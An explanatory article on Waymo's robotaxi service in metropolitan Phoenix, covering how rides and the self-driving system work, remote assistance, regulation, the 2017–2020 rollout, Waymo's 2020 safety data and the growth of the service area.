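# Waymo's Robotaxi Service in Metropolitan Phoenix: Service Area, Rider Access and Evidence of Reliability

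## How the service works and what it offers in late 2026

Waymo is an American company that develops self-driving cars and runs them as taxis, commonly called robotaxis. It began in 2009 as a project inside Google and has been a separate subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, since 2016. Its oldest commercial service covers part of metropolitan Phoenix, Arizona, where members of the public have ridden in cars with nobody at the wheel since October 2020. Passengers book through a phone app and pay a fare, much as with Uber or Lyft.

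In late 2026 the Phoenix service runs day and night over roughly 353 square miles, including at least parts of Phoenix, Scottsdale, Tempe, Mesa, Chandler, Gilbert, Guadalupe, Paradise Valley and Queen Creek. About 1.37 million people live in this area, roughly a quarter of the metropolitan population.

Waymo's Phoenix service area covers about 350 square miles, and the available sources don't support a more precise figure. In August 2026 Waymo added 55 square miles in the East Valley, the suburbs southeast of Phoenix, and put its new total at "more than 350", according to In Business Magazine's *Waymo Expands into East Valley with 55-Square-Mile Addition*. Waymo's map page, *Where you can go*, still gives 315 for Phoenix. That figure is probably out of date, even though the page has been updated since the expansion to include cities that opened to everyone in October. But adding 55 to 315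 gives 370, not 353. Waymo may have rounded one of the numbers or removed some area elsewhere.

Waymo's cars serve the terminals of Phoenix Sky Harbor, the region's main airport, at all hours, and they also serve Scottsdale Airpark. In August, ABC15's *Waymo announces new East Valley coverage for autonomous vehicle passengers* reported that Phoenix-Mesa Gateway would follow "soon", but Waymo had not begun serving it by late November.

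Passengers ride in one of two electric vehicles, the Jaguar I-Pace or the newer Ojai. The I-Pace is an ordinary production SUV to which Waymo adds its sensors and computers. The Ojai is a boxy van with a low floor. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds the base vehicle in Ningbo, and Waymo installs the self-driving equipment at its plant in Mesa. The first Phoenix passengers rode in the van in June 2026, and Waymo opened it to all riders there in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Because the plant is now close to the service area, a finished car in the Phoenix fleet can drive itself out and pick up a paying passenger within minutes.

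On its safety data page, Waymo reports 92.1 million "rider-only" miles in Phoenix through June 2026, about a third of its national total of 271.3 million and more than in any other metropolitan area. A rider-only mile is one driven with nobody in the driver's seat, whether or not the car is carrying a rider.

### One ride, from request to drop-off

A traveller who lands at Sky Harbor and wants to go home to Tempe needs the Waymo app and an account. Adults can open an account freely, and Phoenix also has accounts for teenagers who have a parent's permission. After she enters her address, Waymo chooses the exact pickup and drop-off spots for safety, so she may have to walk at either end. The trip summary shows any walking time, and she can pick another suggested spot or adjust the point on the map.

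The app shows the price before the rider books. Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route and raises it at busy times, such as nights and weekends, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. After the rider books, the map shows the car's route to the rider in green and the route to the destination in blue.

The rider gets an alert when the car is a minute away and another when it arrives. A countdown then starts and runs until she opens the door. The car will generally wait up to five minutes, according to a notice in Waymo's *Announcements*, though it may have to leave sooner on a busy road. When Waymo first served the Sky Harbor terminals, the airport's rules limited the wait there to four minutes. If the rider is late, the ride is canceled and the car leaves, and she may owe a fee and have to book again, according to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*.

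The rider unlocks the car with a phone. Up to four people can ride, in any seat except the driver's. On most trips that seat is empty, though Waymo still puts an employee in some cars to monitor the system. The car doesn't leave until the rider taps "Start ride". If the rider waits too long, a support agent calls in over the speakers.

During the trip, the rider can change the destination, have the car pull over, or end the ride. The car may brake harder than a human driver would. Waymo tells riders to expect this in its *Fully autonomous FAQs* because it designed the system to be cautious. The car may also take an odd route, such as going around a busy intersection or missing a turn because traffic has blocked the lane. The fare stays the same when this happens, but the trip takes longer. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its cities in November 2026, so the whole trip is on surface streets.

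At the destination, the car may stop in a parking lot instead of at the front door. If the spot is bad, the rider can press a button to make the car pull ahead and look for another nearby.

### How the car drives

Waymo calls its combination of hardware and software the "Waymo Driver". According to the company, the software locates the car, identifies what is around it, predicts what will happen next and decides what the car should do.

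Before carrying passengers in a new area, Waymo builds a detailed three-dimensional map of its streets, including the shape of the road, traffic lights and other fixed objects. The car compares its sensor readings with this map to work out its position far more precisely than satellite navigation alone would allow. The need for this map is one reason the service area has a sharp boundary and grows in blocks of square miles.

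The car relies on live sensing for everything that moves. Cameras supply colour and detail, such as the state of a traffic light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance and shape of objects in daylight or darkness. Radar does something similar with radio waves and is good at measuring speed. The Ojai carries 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with small wipers to keep them clean. Waymo's *Redefine how you move around Phoenix* states that the company's vision system can pick out pedestrians and stop signs up to 500 metres away. The software sorts the objects it detects by type. A Waymo safety report (2020) illustrates this with a view of a California intersection in which coloured boxes mark the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with a construction zone ahead.

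The software sorts the objects around the car by type because a cyclist and a parked van are likely to move differently in the next few seconds. It predicts how each nearby road user will likely move, chooses a path and a speed, and keeps revising both as the scene changes. The software runs on a computer inside the car. The car uses a cellular connection to reach Waymo's staff, but it does not need them to steer or brake.

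Engineers describe such a system as Level 4 on a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 2, which covers most driver-assistance products, the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 4 system does all the driving within stated limits, and if something goes wrong it must bring the car to a reasonably safe stop without a human taking over. A Level 5 system would do the same anywhere a person could drive.

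Level 4 means that no human needs to stand ready to drive while the system is within its operating limits (formally, its "operational design domain"), but it does not guarantee that a rider can get a car. The limits cover the kinds of road, the places, the weather and the hours in which the system may drive. They differ from the service area, which is the zone where Waymo picks people up and drops them off. Freeways run through the Phoenix service area, for example, but Waymo's cars do not currently take passengers on them. A storm can also shut down service on streets within the area. Waymo advertises the service as available around the clock, but lists severe weather, safety considerations, technical trouble with the app and public health problems among the reasons a customer may be unable to book.

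### What happens when the car cannot proceed

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation that its software can't resolve, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern could be closing either of two lanes, and the car can send a question about which lane is closed. The person sees live pictures from the exterior cameras and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, can rewind the video, and sends back an answer. Waymo used to call this fleet response and now calls it remote assistance.

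An agent may help by confirming that a lane is closed, suggesting a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, drawing a proposed path. The car's software stays in control throughout and can reject any suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent proposed a path out of a blocked street, but the car waited because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to cross that path.

This is different from driving by remote control. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven operators of autonomous vehicles how they use remote staff, and Senator Markey's office (2026) published the replies. Tesla answered that its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at very low speed and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo answered that it has never used remote driving. Its closest equivalent is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt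 a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, which nobody had used outside training when Waymo replied.

The staffing numbers fit Waymo's description. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. One person could not drive 43 cars at once, or even monitor them properly. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that Waymo was the only company in the inquiry with remote staff overseas. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

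Every company assured Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office questioned this, citing an incident with a Waymo car that the National Transportation Safety Board (the federal agency that examines transport accidents) is investigating. It is also unclear how often the cars need help. Markey asked for the number of requests per mile or per trip, and for the share that changed what the car did. Waymo gave no rate, but replied that it tracks the frequency internally, that the rate per mile has fallen, and that cars resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an agent answers. These claims may be true, but nobody outside the company can check them from the letter.

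Sometimes advice is not enough and the car stops. It may start again by itself once the road clears. If it doesn't, a roadside crew has to travel to the car and drive it away manually, because Waymo has chosen not to drive its cars remotely. Any passenger's trip is on hold until the crew arrives.

### Who has authority over the service

Arizona law allows a company to run cars with no human aboard once it certifies to the state's Department of Transportation, among other things, that the cars can obey traffic law and will stop safely on their own if the system fails.

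Cities have much less say. Waymo fits out its cars in Mesa, yet large residential parts of the city lie outside the service area. Mesa's chief of emerging technology, Ian Linssen, told Axios' *Where Mesa officials want Waymos to go next* (2026) that the city has continually asked the company to extend its coverage. The city can do little more than ask, because Waymo sets the service area. Airports have somewhat more leverage because they control their own kerbs and can decide where a robotaxi may stop and for how long.

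The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the safety of the vehicle itself. Two of its regulatory tools appear repeatedly in Waymo's record, recalls and the Standing General Order. In a recall, a company formally notifies NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect and provides a remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy may be a software update that doesn't require a visit to a workshop. The Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and since amended, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including many that a human driver would consider too minor to report to the police.

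### Two meanings of a good ride

The crash order does not cover rides that never arrive or that end short of the destination. The Phoenix evidence is hard to interpret without separating crash safety from service reliability. Crash safety is how often the cars hit people or things, and how severe those crashes are. Service reliability is how consistently the company accepts a request, starts the trip on time and finishes it at the destination.

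A car can do well on safety and badly on reliability, or the reverse. If it stops at a confusing row of cones and waits forty minutes for a crew, it has hurt nobody, but its passenger may miss a flight. Caution can even improve safety by making the service less reliable, since a parked car is unlikely to hit anything. A taxi driver who always arrives in four minutes but drives recklessly is reliable but unsafe.

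Waymo's 92.1 million miles in Phoenix provide a great deal of evidence about crashes but almost none about whether the service is dependable, because the total includes long detours and miles driven by empty cars after passengers could not find them in time.

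## What "driverless" and "open to the public" meant, 2017 to 2020

Waymo made some kind of announcement about driverless cars in the Phoenix suburbs every year from 2017 to 2020. Someone who read only the headlines could have concluded, almost three years too early, that anyone in Chandler could hail a car with no human driver.

To be "driverless" and "open to the public" in the ordinary sense, the service had to meet four conditions: the driver's seat was empty, the car carried passengers, those passengers were members of the public whom Waymo had not selected, and they were free to talk about the ride. Without the last condition, outsiders had only Waymo's account of the ride. Waymo met these conditions piecemeal and began to combine all four only in October 2020.

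| Date | What began | Driver's seat | Who could ride | Free to talk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Applications for the early rider programme | Test driver | Selected applicants | No |
| October 2017 | Driverless testing in Chandler | Empty | Waymo staff only | Does not apply |
| March 2018 | First early riders without a test driver | Empty, with staff elsewhere in the van | Some early riders | No |
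| December 2018 | Waymo One | Safety driver on nearly all trips | A few hundred early riders, later other invited residents | Yes |
| Summer or autumn 2019 | Regular driverless rides | Empty on a small share of trips | Early riders | No |
| 8 October 2020 | Public opening | Empty | Waymo One customers, then newcomers in stages | Yes |

### Early riders and empty seats

In April 2017 Waymo (2017) invited residents to apply for its early rider programme. A handful of households had already been trying the minivans for a month or two. Waymo promised hundreds more people free rides at any hour within an area about twice the size of San Francisco. Every minivan would have a test driver (Fortune, 2017). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later said that the programme had drawn 20,000 applicants in the Phoenix area, according to Inverse. It had about 400 members at the end of 2018, or around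 one for every fifty applicants. Members had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Waymo began running vans with no one in the driver's seat in Chandler on 19 October 2017 and announced it on 7 November. *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017) reports that an employee sat in the back and could stop the van with a button but could not steer it. In its announcement, Waymo (2017) promised to invite members of the public into these vehicles "over the next few months".

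The number of vans driving this way is hard to establish. Waymo would not tell Krisher how many there were or the exact size of the area they covered. Korosec (2018) wrote in *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* of dozens of empty minivans on the streets of greater Phoenix. Krafcik, however, recalled in Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) that Waymo needed two years to get three cars running driverless at the same time, and another year to reach a hundred. Dozens of vans may have taken turns, but by Krafcik's account hardly any were driving at the same time before late 2019.

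In March 2018 Krafcik told an audience in Austin, Texas, that some early riders were now travelling with nobody behind the wheel, and showed a video in which one of them appeared to fall asleep. A Waymo employee and a camera operator were also in the van, according to GearBrain's *The first riders of Waymo's driverless taxis are already falling asleep*. The riders had been selected and were under a nondisclosure agreement, and Waymo had chosen the footage.

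### The launch of December 2018

Waymo had expected to open a driverless service by the end of 2018. On 5 December it launched Waymo One, a paid service with a Waymo employee at the wheel. In its launch post, Waymo (2018) offered the service to "hundreds of early riders" and said that trained drivers would supervise at first. The company accurately called the service "self-driving", since the software normally drove, but it wasn't driverless, and most people in Chandler couldn't use it.

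Phoenix New Times' *Drivers Needed* (2018) reported that about 400 people could ride within an area of roughly 100 square miles, for about the price of an Uber or Lyft. The newspaper's reporter watched eight self-driving vehicles pull up at Waymo's Chandler depot over half an hour, and every one had a backup driver. Waymo told the newspaper that a fully driverless service was still a long way off.

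Besides changing the fare, Waymo released Waymo One riders from the nondisclosure agreement at launch and let them bring guests. It kept the early rider programme to try new features, including driverless rides. For most of the next two years, then, the passengers who could talk freely about their rides had a safety driver, because driverless rides went only to early riders, who were still bound by the agreement.

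Access widened slowly. In May 2019, new customers still had to live inside the service area and apply for an invitation, according to Fortune (2019). Waymo One had roughly 1,000 members by October 2019, PYMNTS reported, and about 1,500 by March 2020.

### What the passengers complained about

Some riders' opinions became public anyway in August 2019, when The Information, a technology news site, described leaked feedback from more than 10,500 trips taken that July and August. Phoenix passengers gave five stars to 70% of their rides. Their complaints were mostly about ordinary transport problems. One passenger compared his awkward drop-off to being let out by his dad, and others said the car had made them late for work.

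The Information also reported that passengers complained on close to 40% of trips, which seems to conflict with the 70%. The 40% figure probably combines two groups. Brad Templeton's blog post *Is Waymo's 70% satisfaction score bad news or good news* reports that 30% of about 6,100 Phoenix trips were rated below five stars, and that 47% of about 4,000 employee trips in the San Francisco Bay Area had some problem. Pooling the two gives 37%. For Phoenix alone, 30% is probably the better number.

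Templeton thought the scores were a triumph for such a difficult product. That is fair to the engineers, but a commuter choosing between Waymo and Uber has no reason to make allowances for the difficulty. Digital Trends reported that negative feedback had fallen by 10% since earlier in the year.

The ratings are a poor guide to safety. One passenger gave four stars to a ride on which the backup driver took over twice and the minivan got "way too close" to another car, crawled at one point, made a needless lane change and nearly had a collision. The ratings also don't show how a driverless trip would have gone, because on most of these rides an employee could take the wheel if the car got stuck.

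In 2018, Waymo acknowledged to Phoenix New Times that its cars could take too long to merge when other drivers were assertive, slow down for no good reason, or stop somewhere inconvenient for the address. Mapping private property, such as the car park of a large venue, was a continuing problem. TechRadar's *Waymo's stalled progress suggests fully driverless cars still have a long way* relayed a report that the minivans struggled with a junction beside Waymo's own Phoenix-area office and sometimes stopped there suddenly.

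### Driverless rides for a few, then for the public

Accounts differ on when regular driverless rides began. Bloomberg News puts the start in the summer of 2019, but ABC15 reported that Waymo was still emailing riders in October 2019 that "completely driverless Waymo cars are on the way". Waymo may have begun with a few people in the summer and told the rest in the autumn. Riders could not request a driverless car; Waymo decided whether to send one, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Waymo announces completely driverless vehicles*.

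That winter Waymo would not disclose how many driverless trips it had run or how many people had taken one. TechYes (2019) published a reporter's account of the rides, which Waymo allowed at night but not in rain or dust storms. The company had begun to call the rides "rider only", the term it still uses for its mileage.

In early 2020, Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the Phoenix area, according to figures that became public later. Only 5% to 10% of those rides were driverless, or between 50 and 200 a week.

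On 8 October 2020 Waymo (2020) announced that it was opening the driverless service to the general public. That day, only existing Waymo One customers could use it, and Waymo planned to admit new customers over the following weeks. News reports such as The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020) nevertheless described a service that anyone in the region could use by downloading the app. Waymo later added a note to its announcement saying that it had cleared a "long waitlist", but the note is undated, so it doesn't show when a new customer could first get a car on demand.

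The opening was still a real change, because any Waymo One customer could now ride with nobody in the front seats, bring friends and post about the trip. Waymo also announced that all its rides would be driverless for the time being, compared with between 5% and 10% at the start of the year. Part of that increase came from the pandemic, because Waymo had suspended rides with safety drivers in March and would not resume them until it had fitted barriers between the front and back seats. It also cut the service area from about 100 square miles to about 50. Waymo planned to bring safety drivers back later to add capacity and serve a larger area.

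Mileage is a better measure of how much driverless service Waymo had launched. Its cars drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 with nobody in the driver's seat, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. The 2020 total is roughly what six average American drivers cover in a year. Both mileage figures are Waymo's own, as cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. Teoh and colleagues note that many of these miles were driven without a passenger, so even 74,000 overstates how much driverless travel the public got in 2020.

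### The 2020 safety paper

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), written entirely by Waymo employees and published by the company in late 2020, is a detailed record of its driving in Phoenix. It covers 6.1 million miles driven in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven without one between January 2019 and September 2020. About 99% of the miles were therefore driven with a human ready to take over. The roads had speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less, although Waymo's October announcement had described driverless rides on "high-speed roads".

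A safety driver makes the crash record hard to interpret. If the driver takes over and avoids a crash, the log shows no crash, but the software might have had one. Schwall and colleagues therefore simulated what the software would have done without the takeover. They gave the same version of the software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from the moment the driver took over, ran it for a few seconds, and checked whether the simulated minivan would have collided with another road user.

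An overlap did not automatically count as a crash, because the other person might have reacted. For example, if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator kept going, a driver behind who had no need to brake in reality would appear to hit the simulated minivan. In such cases, the researchers replaced the other driver's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. More than 99.9% of takeovers ultimately produced no contact in the simulation.

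That left 47 events. The minivan actually made contact with something or someone in 20 of them, and only in simulation in the other 27. Waymo published the split as 18 actual and 29 simulated because two of the real collisions would have been somewhat worse if the operator had not stepped in, and the researchers counted the worse, simulated versions.

If the simulations are right, human operators prevented more than half of the contacts that the 2019 software would otherwise have had. Counting only real collisions would then have made the software look much better than it was. But the simulations could be wrong in either direction. Waymo built the models of human reactions itself and did not publish them. Each model also gives a single response to a given situation, while a real driver might have been looking at a phone or might have swerved sooner.

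None of the 47 events was likely to cause severe injury. Eight were violent enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, five of them in simulation. In all eight, another road user had made a mistake or broken a rule. One driver ran a red light, for instance, and another was driving the wrong way at night. The minivans never left the road or struck a fixed object, pedestrian or cyclist.

The other drivers' mistakes don't rule out a contribution from the software, however, because a car can obey every traffic rule and still be hard for other people to predict. In three events a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a minivan that had just stopped, and Schwall and colleagues accept that it may have stopped in a way the person did not expect. In four more, all simulated, another car tried to pass on the right while the minivan was slowing to turn right.

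The paper can't show that Waymo was safer than human drivers, and does not claim to. It includes contacts at less than 2 miles per hour, which people hardly ever report to the police, so its counts can't be compared fairly with police statistics. It also acknowledges that 6.1 million miles was too few to estimate how often serious crashes happen. The 65,000 driverless miles were too few to estimate any crash rate, and included one collision, in which another car ran into the back of the minivan.

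### The staff behind a driverless car

Waymo has acknowledged its remote staff since the beginning. In November 2017 it told Krisher that an operations team could answer questions from the cars. A year later it gave Phoenix New Times examples of these questions, such as whether to treat an intersection as a four-way stop when its traffic lights are out.

Waymo added in its 2026 letter to Senator Markey that agents do not watch over particular cars. An agent answers one car's request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next. Some requests are simple checks, such as whether a car is clean or still occupied. A car may also request a second opinion when it could have continued on its own.

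Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that the company uses staff in the Philippines, according to Axios. None of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked, including Waymo, would disclose how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging the system, since the cars resolve most of them without help. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but it doesn't justify withholding how often an agent's answer changed what the car did.

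Staffing limits how much help the agents can give. With about 70 agents on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, there are fewer than two minutes of agent time per ride, including time spent waiting. If a typical exchange takes ten seconds, that is still enough for about ten exchanges per ride. The actual number may be far lower, and only Waymo knows it.

Markey's office also objected to how far some agents are from the cars. The typical one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters much less to someone who takes several seconds to read a scene and reply than it could to someone steering remotely. The office's complaint about licences is stronger, because agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, although Waymo trains them in local road rules.

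A wrong answer from a remote agent is the more serious risk. In the incident that Markey's office cited, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car can reject advice, which should help when its sensors detect something in the suggested path, but this offers less protection when the car requested help because it could not work out the answer itself. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme and, by Waymo's account, confirmed that it followed industry guidelines, but an audit of training and procedures can't measure how often agents are wrong.

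Phil Koopman, a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, goes further and calls these workers remote drivers, which stretches the term because they cannot steer or brake. But Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, is right that the car and its remote staff should be judged together. Waymo's crash figures already cover both, because the cars could call on remote staff during their driverless miles, so they can't be used to judge how well the software would drive without that help.

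## What the service area measures and how it grew

When Waymo opened its driverless cars to the public in October 2020, it offered rides across about 50 square miles of the East Valley. By August 2026 it was advertising more than 350 square miles. These figures measure the size of the service area, so they don't show that the amount of service grew sevenfold.

A trip must start and end inside the service area, but the boundary does not guarantee a particular number of cars or wait time. Waymo can also change which roads its cars may use without changing the boundary. In August 2026 it told Axios that riders would be able to reach its new East Valley territory by freeway, but the suspension of freeway rides that November made this impossible.

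Expanding the service area can make the service worse for a while. When Waymo doubled the area in May 2023, it warned riders in *Phoenix service area expanded* (2023) that waits might rise at first because of higher demand. Waits can also rise because the same number of cars is spread over more land. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is half the square root of the area per car. With 90 idle cars, that distance is half a mile in a 90-square-mile area and about 0.7 miles in a 180-square-mile area. Waymo can offset this by adding cars, but its announcements of the May 2023 and June 2024 expansions don't give the size of the Phoenix fleet.

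### From two zones to one

| Date | Places added | Stated addition (square miles) | Stated total (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Parts of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa | Does not apply | About 50 |
| November 2022 | Central Phoenix, as a separate zone | Not given | Not given |
| December 2022 | More of downtown Phoenix, with a link to the airport | "More than doubling" the downtown zone | 41.2 for the downtown zone alone |
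| May 2023 | Part of Scottsdale, nearly all of Tempe, more of Chandler and Mesa | "Doubling" the whole area | 180 |
| July 2023 | Uptown Phoenix, Gainey Ranch, South Mountain Village, more of downtown Mesa | 45 | 225 |
| June 2024 | North Phoenix as far as Desert Ridge, more of Scottsdale and downtown Mesa, the Talking Stick district | 90 | 315 |
| August 2026 | Parts of Gilbert, more of Chandler, San Tan Ranch | 55 | "More than 350" |

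Waymo expanded into downtown Phoenix in 2022 in much the same way as it had in Chandler, but faster. It sent cars to measure the streets and planned to carry employees first, then "Trusted Testers", its new name for early riders, according to Arizona Technology Council's *Waymo expanding driverless taxi service to downtown Phoenix*. That November, it opened a compact zone in the central city to the public. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo, self-driving ride-hailing service, now available in downtown Phoenix* lists the zone's boundaries as Interstate 17 on the west, State Route 51 on the east, Camelback Road on the north and Jefferson Street on the south.

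In December Waymo extended the zone to 41.2 square miles, more than double its original size, so the first public zone must have been smaller than 21 square miles. TechYes (2022) reported that Waymo took three years to go from limited testing to driverless trips in Chandler, but only six months in downtown Phoenix. Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, cited this as a sign that the company was speeding up. Waymo was speeding up, but a second zone in the same metropolitan area, with the same climate and traffic laws, is an easier test than a new city.

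At the end of 2022, Waymo had two service zones with a gap between them. Riders could travel within either zone but apparently not between them. The December expansion linked downtown to a train station serving Sky Harbor airport, but this was of little use to riders starting in Chandler.

Waymo joined its two Phoenix service zones on 4 May 2023. Planetizen's *Waymo Expansion Makes Phoenix ‘World’s Largest Self-Driving Car Zone’* described zones of 40 and 50 square miles merging into one of 180. Waymo correctly called this doubling the service area, but the number of possible trips grew by more. If each zone is divided into blocks of one square mile, and each combination of a starting block and a finishing block counts as one possible trip, the separate zones allowed 4,100 trips (40 × 40 plus 50 × 50) and the joined zone allowed 32,400 (180 × 180), nearly eight times as many. Most people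 take short trips, so the practical gain was smaller, but this was probably still the most useful expansion Waymo has made in Phoenix.

Waymo next expanded the service area on 7 July 2023, according to North Central News, moving the boundary further north and south of downtown. Phoenix Business Journal's *Waymo adds 45 square miles of driverless ride-hailing service to Phoenix metro* lists Camelback Mountain, the McCormick Ranch district and several resorts as new destinations.

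In June 2024 Waymo expanded its Phoenix service area by 90 square miles, mostly to the north and northeast. Waymo's *Largest Autonomous Ride-Hail Territory in US Now Even Larger* also announced the company's first rides on tribal land, under a partnership with the Salt River Pima–Maricopa Indian Community. The community's Talking Stick Entertainment District has a resort, a baseball complex and a golf venue.

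Then the stated total stopped moving for more than two years. Early in 2026 Axios' *Waymo speeds across America* still put it at 315.

### The missing 17 square miles

Waymo's service area figures are consistent up to 2024. Adding 45 square miles to 180 gives 225, and adding another 90 gives 315. The August 2026 expansion of 55 square miles should have brought the total to 370, but the count is 353, a difference of 17 square miles.

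Waymo's "more than 350" square miles, as ABC15 reported it, could mean 370, but the company's past wording makes that less likely. At the end of 2023, when the service area was 225 square miles, Waymo (2023) described it as "over 225 square miles". If the company used "more than" in the same way in 2026, the real figure is only a little above 350.

Ordinary rounding can't explain the gap either. If Waymo rounds to the nearest five square miles, 315 and 55 could each be at most 2.5 too high, so the true sum would be at least 365. The 315 figure may itself be a running total of three rounded figures (180, 45 and 90), but even with four rounding errors, the true sum would be at least 360.

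Two other explanations are more plausible. Waymo may have removed about 17 square miles between June 2024 and August 2026, through one large cut or many small adjustments. Or the 55 square miles may be a gross figure that includes some area already inside the boundary or area that Waymo planned to open later, in which case the net gain was about 38 square miles.

The public figures are not enough to determine which is right, but comparing dated copies of the boundary from before and after the expansion would answer the question.

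The difference between the two totals affects estimates of growth. The August expansion enlarged the service area by 17% if the new total is 370 square miles and by 12% if it is 353. The difference hardly matters to riders, who can check an address in the app.

### The same area, many more miles

The two-year pause in the map is useful because it shows what happened to the service while the area held still.

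Waymo publishes running totals of its rider-only miles. The Phoenix total was 15.4 million in June 2024, according to The Verge Today, and 46.39 million a year later, according to EVMagz. Waymo gives 92.12 million for June 2026. The cars therefore drove about 31.0 million miles in the first year and 45.7 million in the second, an increase of 48%, while the stated service area remained 315 square miles.

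On an average day, the cars drove about 270 miles per square mile of the service area in the first year and about 400 in the second, though the area shown on the map did not change.

In the years before June 2024, Waymo enlarged the public service area from 50 to 315 square miles, and its driverless cars covered 15.4 million miles. They drove twice as far in the following twelve months, although Waymo announced no expansion.

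Growth slowed in 2026, a slowdown that the yearly totals don't show. Waymo's cars drove 22.2 million miles in the second half of 2025 and 23.5 million in the first half of 2026, a rise of only 6%. The cumulative total Waymo reported rose from 68.61 million miles through December 2025 to 80.55 million through March 2026, or 11.9 million miles in the first quarter. Mileage then fell to 11.6 million in the second quarter, possibly because Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways for part of the spring and summer. Most of the growth had happened by the end of 2025, and Waymo enlarged the map only after growth had levelled off.

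Miles driven indicate the amount of service better than the size of the service area does, even though they include detours and driving without passengers. A count of completed trips in Phoenix, with waiting times by neighbourhood, would be far more informative.

Waymo publishes a file alongside its safety data that shows how its mileage is distributed across each city, so that researchers can adjust crash rates for location (Waymo, 2025). The file could also show which parts of the service area the cars drive in often and which they rarely visit, although a car passing through a neighbourhood hasn't necessarily picked anyone up there.

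### Who lives outside the boundary

News reports have tended to exaggerate how much of Phoenix Waymo's service area covers. In 2023 The Copper Courier ran a story saying the robotaxis could take passengers through "most of the Phoenix area", when the service area was 180 square miles. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the June 2024 expansion opened "nearly half the city". Half of the city of Phoenix would be about 260 of its 520 square miles. That would have left only 55 of Waymo's 315 square miles for Tempe, Scottsdale, Chandler, Mesa and the tribal land combined, although the original East Valley zone alone covered about 50.

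The share of Phoenix that Waymo covers depends heavily on how Phoenix is defined. The official metropolitan area, Maricopa and Pinal counties, has more than 14,000 square miles of land. Waymo serves about 2.4% of that, but the comparison is unfair because most of the land is desert, mountain or farmland.

The Census Bureau's "urban area" is a more sensible yardstick because it leaves out most of the empty land. In 2020 it had about 4 million residents on about 1,100 square miles. Waymo's service area covers roughly a third of that land and has roughly a third of the residents, 1.37 million. This makes it about as densely populated as the rest of the urban area, so Waymo hasn't simply picked out the densest part.

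The service area includes a third of the residents, but Waymo can serve a trip only if it both starts and ends inside the area. It can therefore serve at most a third of trips that begin at home. If destinations were spread as widely as homes, it could serve only about one in nine. The real share is probably well above that, because most trips are short and the area includes downtown, the main airport and Arizona State University's Tempe campus.

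The largest gap in the service area appears to be in the west. The first downtown zone stopped at Interstate 17, and the places Waymo has named in later expansions lie mainly to the north, south and east. None is in Glendale, Peoria or Surprise, West Valley cities with about 580,000 residents in total in 2020. Waymo's map page describes the territory as running from downtown Phoenix to Scottsdale and the East Valley. A household in Surprise therefore seems to have no access to the service.

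The service area boundary runs through Mesa. The original 2020 zone included part of the city, and Waymo added most of downtown Mesa in 2023. Some residential areas are still outside the boundary, so people who live there may see Waymo's cars every day but can't take one home.

The landmarks listed in Waymo's announcements are weak evidence of whether the boundary also follows income or car ownership. The resorts and golf courses suggest a preference for wealthier places, but the map also includes South Mountain Village, in a historically poorer part of Phoenix. Answering the question would require comparing neighbourhood census figures on each side of the boundary, especially for households without a car.

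### Why Waymo expands where it does

Waymo's stated reasons for expanding are mostly commercial. In its May 2023 announcement, Waymo described Phoenix and San Francisco as two of the country's most lucrative and fastest-growing ride-hailing markets. It said Sky Harbor had handled more than 44 million passengers the year before and called the airport "a significant commercial opportunity". It also quoted Scottsdale's tourism body, which counts 9.7 million visitors a year.

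Visitors are attractive customers for a taxi company because many arrive without a car. The June 2024 expansion also targeted visitors. Waymo promoted it to "tourists and golf-lovers" and listed resorts, a tournament golf course and a shopping district. These announcements were written to attract riders, so they emphasize appealing destinations, and Waymo may have had other reasons for expanding that it didn't advertise.

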